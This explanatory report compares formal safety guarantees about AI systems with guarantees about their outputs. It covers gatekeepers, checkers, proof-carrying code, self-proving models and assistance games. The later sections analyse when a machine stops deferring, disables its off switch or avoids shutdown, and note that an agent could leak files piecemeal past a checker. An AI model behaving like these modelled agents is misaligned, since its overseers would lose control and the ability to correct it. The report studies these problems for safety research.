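# Verifying AI systems themselves versus verifying the plans and artifacts they produce

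## What a formal safety guarantee consists of

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system has a stated property. Engineers have long applied it to small pieces of critical software, such as the core of an operating system, and some AI researchers now want to base AI safety on it. They want to prove, from assumptions that anyone can inspect, that an AI system will not cause certain harms. The proof can be about the AI itself (its objective, its training or its trained network) or about the programs, controllers and plans it produces, taken one at a time. Both approaches use the same basic parts.

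### Proof compared with testing

Most assurance about software comes from testing, bug-hunting and code review (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the right one, which shows whether the program is correct for that input only. A program that reads a 100-byte file has more than 10^240 possible inputs, so a tester can only sample them, and an attacker can search for failures among the rest.

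A proof covers all inputs at once by reasoning about how the program works. Suppose a program walks through a list and must never read past its end. The proof only has to show that the program starts at a position inside the list, and that any step that begins inside the list also ends inside it. Those two facts cover lists of every length, including lengths nobody has tested.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to try to crash it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the project automatically converted these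 tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB makes the program fail. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A proof rules out only violations of the property someone specified, which here was the absence of memory errors, so a verified library can still return a wrong answer.

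### World model, specification and verifier

Memory safety is a convenient property because it refers only to the computer. Most harms that people fear from AI happen outside the computer. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) point out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that programmers define the correctness of ordinary software against a fixed and known model of the machine, while an AI system, especially a robot, acts in an environment that its designer only partly knows. A safety proof about such a system therefore needs an explicit description of that environment.

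*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in May 2024 by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change the part of the world that matters for safety. The safety specification is a formal statement of which behaviour or effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes whether the specification holds, given the world model, and supplies evidence that others can audit.

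For example, suppose a battery serving an electricity grid can store 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). Its operator wants the charge to always stay between 10 and 90 MWh, because very high and very low charge wear out the cells. At short intervals, a controller reads the charge meter and the grid's latest request, then decides how fast to charge or discharge. The world model describes how the stored energy responds to each command, including how much is lost during charging and discharging and how quickly the battery's power can change. It also describes how far off the meter can be. The specification is the range from 10 to 90 MWh. The verifier has to establish that the controller never takes the charge outside that range if the battery behaves as the model describes.

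Appendix B of the paper states the framework formally. Write π for the policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history of observations. For the battery, a history is the record of meter readings and grid requests so far, and an action is a power setting. Write *W* for the world model. The specification *S* takes the policy and the world model together and gives the pair a score:

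*S*(π, *W*) ∈ [0, 1]

The verifier *V* takes all three and returns a result, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if that result lies in a set *P* of permitted results:

*V*(π, *W*, *S*) ∈ *P*

The specification scores the policy and the model as a pair because a policy is not safe or unsafe by itself. The same controller might score 1 with a model of a new battery and 0 with a model of a worn one whose meter drifts. The score runs from 0 to 1 so that it can express a probability, such as the chance that the charge stays in range for a whole year. An operator who wants no exceptions can restrict the score to 0 or 1.

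The verifier is separate from the specification because the true score may be impossible to compute, though people can often get a bound on it. If *V* returns a proved lower bound on the score, *P* might contain every bound of 0.999 or more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives examples of both a yes-or-no proof (two subsystems never operate at the same time) and a proved bound (at most a 1% chance that a subsystem's temperature exceeds 15 °C). The definition also admits verifiers that prove much less, and the 2024 paper ranks verifiers on a scale of strength. Because the definition is so broad, readers learn little from the label "guaranteed safe" until someone specifies *W*, *S*, *V* and *P*.

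### Why checking is easier than finding

In its strong forms the verifier produces a proof certificate: a record of a proof that another program can confirm without repeating the search that found it. The program that accepts or rejects the proof is the checker. (The literature on guaranteed safe AI often says "verifier" for this too.)

A fully formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an axiom, a stated assumption, or the result of applying one of a fixed set of rules to earlier lines. A checker confirms this line by line and doesn't need to understand why the proof takes the route it does. Finding a proof is much harder, because at each point many moves are legal and few lead anywhere. With ten legal moves at each of 40 steps, there are 10^40 possible sequences, while the checker reads only 40 lines. Mathematicians and AI systems don't search blindly, but finding a proof is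 still harder for them than checking one.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case. Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim down around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Other mathematicians took months to verify its 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable mathematics. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read all of it to know that the theorem holds, because a computer can check the proof.

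Proof is attractive when the author is an AI because a checker can catch errors in the proof. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that it does not matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, since the checker, which is a small amount of code, will reject anything invalid and force another attempt. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark raises the worry that a person will write a specification and a powerful AI will return a tool and a proof that are both far too long for anyone to read. A checker removes the need to read the proof, but a person still has to read the statement being proved, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

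### Soundness, and models that allow too much

The guarantee depends on the checker being sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. A sound checker may still reject true claims or run out of time on them, which adds work but does not compromise safety. Safety therefore does not require completeness, the ability to verify every true claim.

The same distinction applies to world models. A model is sound if all its claims are true, even if it leaves out a great deal. It can therefore be sound without being exact, which answers the common objection that no model of a real environment is ever exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model whose only claim is that a temperature will stay below 50. That claim is correct whether the actual temperature turns out to be 31 or 48.

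A sound overapproximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. The battery's engineers may not know exactly how much energy it loses in charging, but they can measure upper and lower limits on the loss and write a model that allows any loss between them, along with every request the grid could make. They do not need to assign a probability to each value. If a proof shows that the controller keeps the charge in range in every case the model allows, the controller will also do so on the real battery, because the real battery's behaviour is one of those cases.

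The looser the model, the more often the verifier rejects a controller that would have worked. A model in which the charge can jump to any value at any moment is sound, but no controller would pass. The practical work is to make a model tight enough to be useful while keeping it sound, and accuracy in the everyday sense does not ensure soundness. The same reply to critics mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hard part was simulating the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the researchers approximated with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no certified limit on its error, so a proof about the simulated robot would not have carried over to the real one.

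### The trusted base

Every guarantee depends on things that must be correct but that nobody has proved, which together form its trusted base. A good way to judge a formal result is to look at what its trusted base contains and how large it is.

In the recent AlphaProof Code project at Google DeepMind, Chaudhuri and colleagues used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal, down to the instructions that the processor executes. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of what each processor instruction does. Reviewers can read that much, with effort. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks the proofs, and the physical chip also have to work correctly.

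Engineers can shrink a trusted base over time. The classic example is the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core. In 2009, the research group Trustworthy Systems proved that the kernel's C code matched its specification. The compiler and linker, which turn C code into machine instructions, remained in the trusted base until later proofs covered the machine code itself. The proof checker is also part of the trusted base, and the seL4 project says its checker, Isabelle/HOL, keeps the code that people must trust to a minimum. The group acknowledges that faults can still occur in the remaining assumptions.

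For the battery, the trusted base includes the checker, the hardware that runs the controller, the world model and the specification. The last two deserve the most suspicion.

### Two gaps

A formally specified system can fail in two ways. The program may not do what the specification requires, or it may do exactly that and still lead to a bad outcome because the specification does not match the world. A valid proof rules out only the first kind of failure, and only if the trusted base is correct.

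As Russell and colleagues explain, a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ." The theorem can be true but useless because φ is false. For example, the battery's meter might drift further than the model allows, so that the charge sinks to 6 MWh while the controller reads 11. The theorem can also be useless when φ holds, if ψ is a poor statement of what people wanted. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. Similarly, a battery controller that refused every request from the grid might keep its charge in range for years but would be worthless in a blackout. More proof does not help here, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition against which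 anyone could verify ψ.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI emphasize this gap. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, where the guarantee covered the onboard software but nobody had proved anything about the physical process of landing. A reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, concedes that the guarantees are about a model. It argues that a sound overapproximation still supports real conclusions, that monitors can watch for departures from the model at runtime, and that every other approach to AI safety also relies on assumptions about the world, usually without writing them down. The last point seems right and supports making assumptions explicit, but it does not show that anyone can write sound ones for a setting much messier than a battery.

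### The AI, or the AI's output?

According to the 2024 paper, a guarantee follows if "the AI (or the AI's output)" satisfies the specification. This wording loosely groups two different engineering projects. An AI might run the grid battery itself, hour by hour, in which case π is the AI's own behaviour and the proof has to cover whatever the AI might do there. Or an AI might write a controller of a few hundred lines and hand it over, in which case π is the controller. The formal definition fits both because it requires only a policy.

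The literature also varies in whether it describes verifying the AI or its outputs, and the framework does not settle which people should try to verify. In the paper's abstract, the verifier certifies that the AI satisfies the specification. In the summary in the later reply to critics, the AI's outputs pass through a check before they reach the world. The paper groups agendas of both kinds in one family. The family includes assistance games, which try to give an AI an objective that makes it defer to people's preferences. It also includes Dalrymple's own Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, in which a "gatekeeper" keeps an autonomous agent within agreed limits, and Tegmark's proposal that a powerful AI should deliver tools with proofs attached.

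## The two things a guarantee can be about

### Two definitions

Verifying an AI and verifying its output require proving different theorems. Let *x* be an input, such as a task or a history of observations, and let *A*(*x*) be the AI's output. Safe(*x*, *y*) means that output *y* is acceptable for input *x* under a fixed safety specification and world model.

An agent guarantee is a proof about the AI itself:

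for every *x* in a stated range *X*: Safe(*x*, *A*(*x*))

The engineers choose *X* in advance and prove the statement once. After that, nobody has to check individual outputs as long as the inputs stay inside *X*. If the AI picks its outputs partly at random, the statement must hold for every output it might pick, or at least with a stated high probability.

An artifact guarantee depends on a checker, which reads an input, an output and a certificate *c*, and then accepts or rejects. The checker has to be sound:

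for every *x*, *y* and *c*: if Check(*x*, *y*, *c*) accepts, then Safe(*x*, *y*)

Each acceptance then gives a guarantee about one output. The guarantee does not depend on the AI, *A*, so it holds whether the output came from a language model, a student or a random-number generator.

Both designs therefore need someone to prove a general theorem once. For an agent guarantee, the theorem is about *A*, which in a large language model consists of billions of learned numbers. For an artifact guarantee, it is about the checker, which can be tiny. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts the human-written code needed to check a formal proof at a few hundred lines. Retraining changes *A*, so the engineers have to redo an agent guarantee, but it leaves the checker unchanged.

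If an AI runs the grid battery directly, *x* is the history of meter readings and grid requests. If the AI writes a controller instead, *x* is a description of the battery, and Safe(*x*, *y*) means that controller *y* keeps the charge in range for every history the description allows. One artifact guarantee can cover years of behaviour because the controller is a fixed program that runs without the AI.

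### The same choice in compilers

Software engineers faced this choice with compilers long before they faced it with AI. A compiler bug can silently turn a correct source program into faulty machine code, and then properties proved of the source no longer hold for the code that runs. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy compares several ways to prevent this.

Proving a compiler correct and checking its translations one by one both require a definition of a correct translation. Leroy defines a program's observable behaviour as its record of inputs and outputs, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading outside an array. The notation *x* ≈ *y* means that if the source program *x* cannot go wrong, then the compiled program *y* cannot go wrong either and has only behaviours that *x* could have had. The compiled program need not have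 all of *x*'s possible behaviours, because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression.

A verified compiler comes with a proof that *x* ≈ *y* whenever the compiler outputs *y* for *x*. This is an agent guarantee, with the compiler in place of the AI. Leroy's compiler, CompCert, has such a proof for a large subset of C. It took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, about three quarters of them for the correctness proof. The compiled code ran only 7% slower on average than code from the standard compiler GCC at its first optimization level.

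Translation validation checks each translation a compiler produces instead of proving the compiler correct. A validator compares *x* with *y* and returns "true" only if it can establish that *x* ≈ *y*. No program can decide this in every case, so a validator cannot recognize every correct translation and should return "false" when it cannot establish that *x* ≈ *y*. The validator may have bugs too, so Leroy calls it verified only if someone has proved that, for every *x* and *y*, the result "true" implies *x* ≈ *y*. This is the soundness condition for an artifact guarantee that does not use a certificate.

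Leroy then combines an unverified compiler with a verified validator:

1. Run the compiler on *x*. If it reports an error, report an error.
2. If it outputs *y*, run the validator on *x* and *y*.
3. If the result is "true", output *y*. Otherwise, report an error.

The combination meets the definition of a verified compiler. It outputs *y* only when the validator has returned "true", which implies *x* ≈ *y* because the validator is sound. This argument uses no facts about the original compiler. Leroy concludes that verifying a validator is an attractive alternative to verifying a compiler if the validator is smaller and simpler.

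CompCert, the standard example of a verified compiler, uses the method internally. Its intermediate code stores values in an unlimited number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage slots that its instructions use. The compiler must assign variables to slots so that no two variables in use at the same time share one. This amounts to colouring a graph so that connected points get different colours. Leroy found the standard colouring algorithm hard to prove correct, so CompCert runs an unverified version of it. A small verified program then checks that conflicting variables have different slots, that no variable occupies a register it conflicts with, and that whole numbers and decimals go into the right kind of slot. If a check fails, compilation stops.

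### Evidence supplied with the output

A validator has to work out for itself why a translation is correct. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) instead leaves the proving to the program's supplier, and the proof shows only that the program is safe to run, not that it matches a source program. Before accepting machine code from an untrusted supplier, a host computer publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations it allows and the conditions that must hold when the code starts and ends. The supplier sends the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. From the code, the host computes a logical formula that, if true, implies the code obeys the policy, and checks that the proof proves this formula. Because the host computes the formula itself, a supplier cannot get dangerous code accepted by attaching a valid proof of something irrelevant.

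The host does not need to know who the supplier is. A digital signature would identify the author, but Necula points out that trusted people also make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. If an attacker alters the code or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it passes, the altered code is still safe. After one successful check, the host can run the program any number of times at full speed, without run-time checks. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) had earlier described the method for an operating-system kernel that accepts programs from untrusted sources.

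One of Necula's examples is a hand-optimized routine that adds the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only permitted memory and to return a whole number. A routine that returned zero for every list would also meet that policy.

Computer scientists have applied the same idea to ordinary calculations. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns, with each output, easily checked evidence that no bug has corrupted that output. Mehlhorn's talk of the same title gives the example of deciding whether two colours are enough to colour a graph. A conventional program outputs only "yes" or "no". A certifying program supports a "yes" with the colouring and a "no" with a closed loop that has an odd number of points, which can't be two-coloured because the colours would have to alternate around it. A checker can confirm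 either kind of evidence without knowing how the program found it. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, by Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, notes that verifying implementations of complex algorithms was beyond automatic tools, but verifying the checkers was feasible.

### An untrusted AI inside a verified system

Leroy's construction also works with an AI in place of the compiler. Instead of an error message, the system needs a fallback: an output *f*(*x*) that engineers have proved safe for every input *x* in the range. The combined system works as follows:

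1. The AI proposes an output *y* with a certificate *c*.
2. The gatekeeper runs Check(*x*, *y*, *c*).
3. If the checker accepts, the gatekeeper releases *y*. If the checker rejects or runs out of time, the gatekeeper releases *f*(*x*).

This system, *A*′, satisfies Safe(*x*, *A*′(*x*)) for every *x* in the range. If the gatekeeper releases *y*, then *y* is safe because the checker is sound, and if it releases the fallback, the engineers have already proved that safe. The result has exactly the form of an agent guarantee, with *A*′ in place of *A*. The engineers have verified the whole system without proving anything about the AI, its most complicated part. The argument holds whatever the AI outputs, provided those outputs reach the world only through the gatekeeper. Dalrymple and colleagues regard that restriction as a core feature of guaranteed safe AI.

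Conversely, someone who has proved that an AI is safe for every input can apply the theorem to one input to get a proof about that output. Leroy notes that a verified compiler can, at least in theory, use this method to produce a proof with each program it compiles. Logically, then, either kind of guarantee can yield the other. In practice, the designs differ in which component someone has to prove correct, and a checker is usually far smaller than the system whose outputs it checks.

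The fallback is easy to overlook because a compiler's is just an error message, which is safe since no program runs. Stopping a machine already in motion may be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller should not simply be switched off on the road. They call for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. That backup belongs to the verified part of the system and needs its own proof.

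### No promise of a useful answer

A checker can ensure that the system either releases a safe output or refuses, but it cannot make the AI produce anything worth releasing. Leroy observes that a compiler that reports an error for every program would count as verified but be useless. Similarly, if an AI produces only nonsense, *A*′ will always release the fallback and remain safe.

Adding usefulness to the specification solves half of this problem. The battery's operator could require a controller to keep the charge in range and meet at least 95% of the grid's reasonable requests. Every controller that passed would then be useful, but the AI might never find one that passes. In principle, an agent guarantee could rule this out, because a proof that *A*(*x*) meets the full requirement for every *x* would also show that the AI always produces an acceptable answer. With a checker, the only evidence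 that the AI will produce one is its record of passing. Leroy likewise treats a compiler's success rate as a matter of quality to establish by testing.

This division of labour works well for many tasks, because a failure of the AI wastes time and money but does no harm. It works less well where people depend on the answer. If a hospital needs power and the gatekeeper has rejected every plan for supplying it, the rejections may themselves do harm. Operators also have a reason to loosen the specification or bypass the gatekeeper if it rejects nearly everything.

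### A small network made by a larger AI

Some systems fit neither definition neatly. Suppose a large AI trains a small neural network to control the battery, and a verification tool proves that this network keeps the charge in range for every history the model allows. The proof is about a trained network, so it looks like an agent guarantee. But the large AI also produced that network, and the proof would be equally valid if the same network had come from somewhere else.

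Both descriptions are correct, because the label depends on which system one calls the AI. The proof is an agent guarantee if the AI is the small network, and an artifact guarantee if it is the large AI that produced the network. The trusted base includes the tool, the specification, the world model, and a formal description of how the network computes, including how the chip rounds numbers. It does not include the large AI or its training process. The same ambiguity arises when an AI approves its own successor, since the successor is both an artifact and an agent.

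The network is just as hard to verify when we call it an artifact, and the difficulty still depends on its size and structure. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers can avoid this problem by replacing the network with conventional software. An AI might write the program directly, or automated tools might extract the algorithm that a network has learned and rewrite it as code. The large AI still does the inventive work, but the result is code, which existing verification methods handle well.

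### An agent whose every action passes a check

Now suppose a language model runs the battery itself. It chooses a new power setting every minute, and a gatekeeper checks each setting before it takes effect. Each artifact is a single action. Proving that each action is safe when taken does not automatically prove that the whole day is safe, because an action that is harmless now can make later harm unavoidable.

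Say the battery holds 87.5 MWh and is charging at 60 MW, which adds 1 MWh a minute if we ignore losses. At best, the power can fall steadily to zero over four minutes, during which the battery takes in another 2 MWh. If the language model starts cutting the power now, the charge will level off at 89.5 MWh. If it waits one more minute, the charge will be 88.5 MWh, still within the limit, but it will then rise to at least 90.5 MWh whatever the model does next.

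The checker therefore has to test for more than immediate safety. The fallback here is to cut the power as fast as possible and leave it at zero. The engineers first define a set of recoverable states, from which the fallback keeps the charge in range from then on. The checker accepts an action only if the charge stays in range during the next minute and every outcome the world model allows is recoverable. By induction, a battery that starts in a recoverable state will be in one after every step, whether the gatekeeper releases the proposed action or the fallback, so the charge never leaves the range.

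This proves an agent guarantee about the language model and the gatekeeper together, although nobody has proved anything about the language model alone. The trusted base contains the checker, the world model, the specification, the fallback and the connections that send every action through the gatekeeper. It also includes the meter's stated error limit, because the checker needs it to know which states the battery might be in.

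Many language-model agents do things that are much harder to specify, such as writing emails and giving advice. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. The checker also needs the agent's history as input, because otherwise the agent could send out a confidential file in small pieces that each look harmless.

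Engineers can choose how much the AI submits at a time: one action, a plan for the next hour or a permanent controller. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that shorter periods make verification easier. But the checker then has to run more often and finish sooner, and the AI stays involved for as long as the system operates.

### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a verification algorithm that the answer is right. Their definitions give an artifact guarantee, although the title may suggest an agent guarantee. They separately define a measure of how often the model's answers pass verification.

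Their framework is the interactive proof, a standard idea in theoretical computer science. A prover claims that *y* is the correct answer to *x*. The verifier (the checker, in this report) asks questions over one or more rounds and then accepts or rejects. A person designs the verifier for one kind of problem and proves that it is sound, meaning that for every prover, input and wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most a small number *s*. The bound holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code.

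When *s* is above zero, the trusted base has to include a source of randomness, because the prover must not know the questions in advance. The chance of accepting a wrong answer also grows with the number of attempts. If *s* is one in a thousand and an untrusted AI can try 1,000 times with fresh questions, the chance that at least one wrong answer is accepted can be as high as 63%. Requiring the prover to pass two independent runs of the protocol each time reduces *s* to one in a million and the overall chance to about 0.1%.

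Amit and colleagues distinguish the verifier's soundness, which covers every input, from the model's verifiability, which is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer when the input comes from a stated distribution. If verifiability equals β, the model answers correctly with probability at least β − *s* on that distribution. Because verifiability is an average, it gives no assurance about any particular input.

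They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. As proof, the model supplies the numbers 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both inputs. These checks are enough because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger. In this proof system *s* is zero, meaning that no supporting numbers can make the verifier accept a wrong answer.

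The researchers trained small transformers (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then tested how often the models could prove their answers on 1,000 new pairs.

| What the model learned from | Correct answers | Answers proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
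| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The best prover was right 98.6% of the time but proved only 96.0% of its answers, so a user would have had to reject a correct answer for about 2.6% of the pairs. With the model trained on answers and proofs alone, the figure was 38.5%. The guarantee requires users to reject unproved answers, even correct ones. Better training can make these rejections less frequent, but the guarantee doesn't depend on training. Even a model trained to deceive the verifier could not get a wrong answer accepted.

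The trusted base here consists only of the verifier, the computer that runs it and the undisputed definition of a greatest common divisor. Few tasks outside mathematics have such a clear definition. Amit and colleagues' methods also require a separately trained model for each task.

Other researchers have tried to cover more tasks by changing the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies trained verifiers rather than the hand-written ones used in self-proving models. Proving that a trained verifier is sound requires an agent guarantee for the verifier, because soundness is a claim about everything the neural network will do. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who reviews a model's answer and may make mistakes. It distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance for every strategy the prover could use from those that limit only the average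 error over a range of tasks. A low average error is not enough for an untrusted AI, because the AI may offer exactly the wrong answers that the reviewer tends to miss.

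## Agents whose objective or training is meant to guarantee good behaviour

If engineers know what an AI's objective is, or what its training turns it into, they may be able to prove how it will behave without examining each output. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from the AI's objective, while Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, starts from its training. Both have theorems, but these concern idealized agents, so their value depends on how closely a real system matches the ideal.

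### Provably beneficial AI

In most AI research, a designer gives a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. This is risky because people are bad at writing down what they want. It also gives the machine a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, proposes three different principles:

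1. The machine's only purpose is to realize human values.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those values are.
3. It learns about them by observing the choices people make.

Russell calls a machine provably beneficial if a person can expect more reward with the machine than without it, whatever that person's reward function is. He says such proofs exist in some simple cases, under assumptions that are "reasonable (if not strictly true)". The guarantee covers average reward, so it permits occasional harm if the machine does enough good the rest of the time.

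### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the three principles into a mathematical game between a human and a machine. Later papers call it an assistance game. Its parts are:

- a set of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the machine;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
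- a set of possible reward parameters θ, which describe what the human might want;
- a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- a prior, meaning the probability of each starting state and each θ before the game begins;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Chance picks θ at the start. Only the human observes it, though both the human and the machine know the prior. At each step they both see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward. Russell assumes only that people act as if they knew θ, not that they can write it down.

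Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the machine. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the machine watches, and then the machine makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the human did that here, the machine would conclude that staples are more valuable and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, those two items are worth only 1.00, but a machine that takes this as a sign of near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the human's items but gains 4.1 on the machine's.

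Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the machine can play optimally using only the current state and the probabilities it currently assigns to the possible values of θ. Good behaviour in the game therefore depends heavily on those probabilities being accurate.

### The off-switch theorem

The best-known result about these games concerns shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a machine that can take some action worth *U* to the human, but doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the switch. Write π(*U*) for the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. The machine's incentive to defer is

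Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

Δ is the expected value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative. According to the theorem, Δ is never negative if the human allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0. If the machine also assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative, then Δ is greater than 0, and deferring is the machine's only optimal choice. This is because a human who always decides correctly blocks only harmful actions, which would also lower the machine's own payoff.

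Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who makes no errors allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20, or 6 − 14*e*. This is better than switching off only while *e* is below 3/7, about 43%. Above that, the machine switches itself off, which does no harm. The danger comes when the machine is more confident:

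| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring pays while *e* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | never |

In the last three rows, a machine that stops deferring goes ahead without asking. A machine certain that the action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human and loses by deferring to anyone else.

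### The human's judgement

The theorem's first premise is that the human decides correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew this was too strong, and gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They therefore also studied a human whose mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. If the machine's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

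Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *C* is the event that the human overrules what the machine would have done alone. Deferring to the human is worthwhile when the machine is very uncertain and the human's decisions track the action's value closely. It is no longer worthwhile when the machine is confident in its own estimate and predicts that the human will overrule it for poor reasons.

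Even a small chance of a misleading answer can make an assistant better off not deferring to its user. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like an expensive hotel, with the value of booking spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and deferring to an infallible user has an expected value of 40.5. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Answers can mislead because of a faulty microphone, but also because people lie about what they want, sometimes even to themselves.

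One could reply that a machine shouldn't defer to a person who is likely to be wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) concludes that a machine with a perfect model of the human can always do better than blind obedience, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until such models exist. Neth accepts that refusing to defer can be rational, but points out that whether it is reasonable depends on the machine's prior. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but if they have to get the prior right instead, that is presumably just as hard.

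Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough if the machine knows things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) gives an example in which a machine has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version the code was written for. Each combination is equally likely. The code for 1.0 is worth 3 on the right version and −1 on the wrong one, where it fails harmlessly. The code for 2.0 is worth 5 on the right version and −5 on the wrong one, where it crashes the computer.

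If the machine always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best joint policy averages 1.75: the machine runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Garber and colleagues proved that the machine can always defer without lowering the expected payoff if the human knows everything it knows. Between that case and its opposite, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. This weakens the off-switch theorem where people need it most, because an AI that is hard to shut down probably knows a good deal that its operators don't.

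### A wrong prior or reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when programmers make a mistake in a machine's reward function. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 to the human in half of cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is worth 1. The human knows which case applies. With probability 10%, the machine's reward function contains a sign error, so it assigns +54 to the harmful outcome.

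A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The fault and the harmful case coincide 5% of the time, so the human loses 2.5 on average, more than they can ever gain from the game. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The command gives the machine evidence about which case applies (θ), but no amount of such evidence can correct the machine's error, which is in the formula that turns cases into values.

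Carey then tried hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown command. This restores a positive expected value of 0.9, because the human can steer a working machine to the safe action and shut a faulty one down. The hard-coding fails if the machine can avoid reaching the state where the command works. Rewarding the machine for shutting down by as much as its expected reward from continuing doesn't reliably fix this, since even a tiny benefit from avoiding that state is enough to make the machine avoid it.

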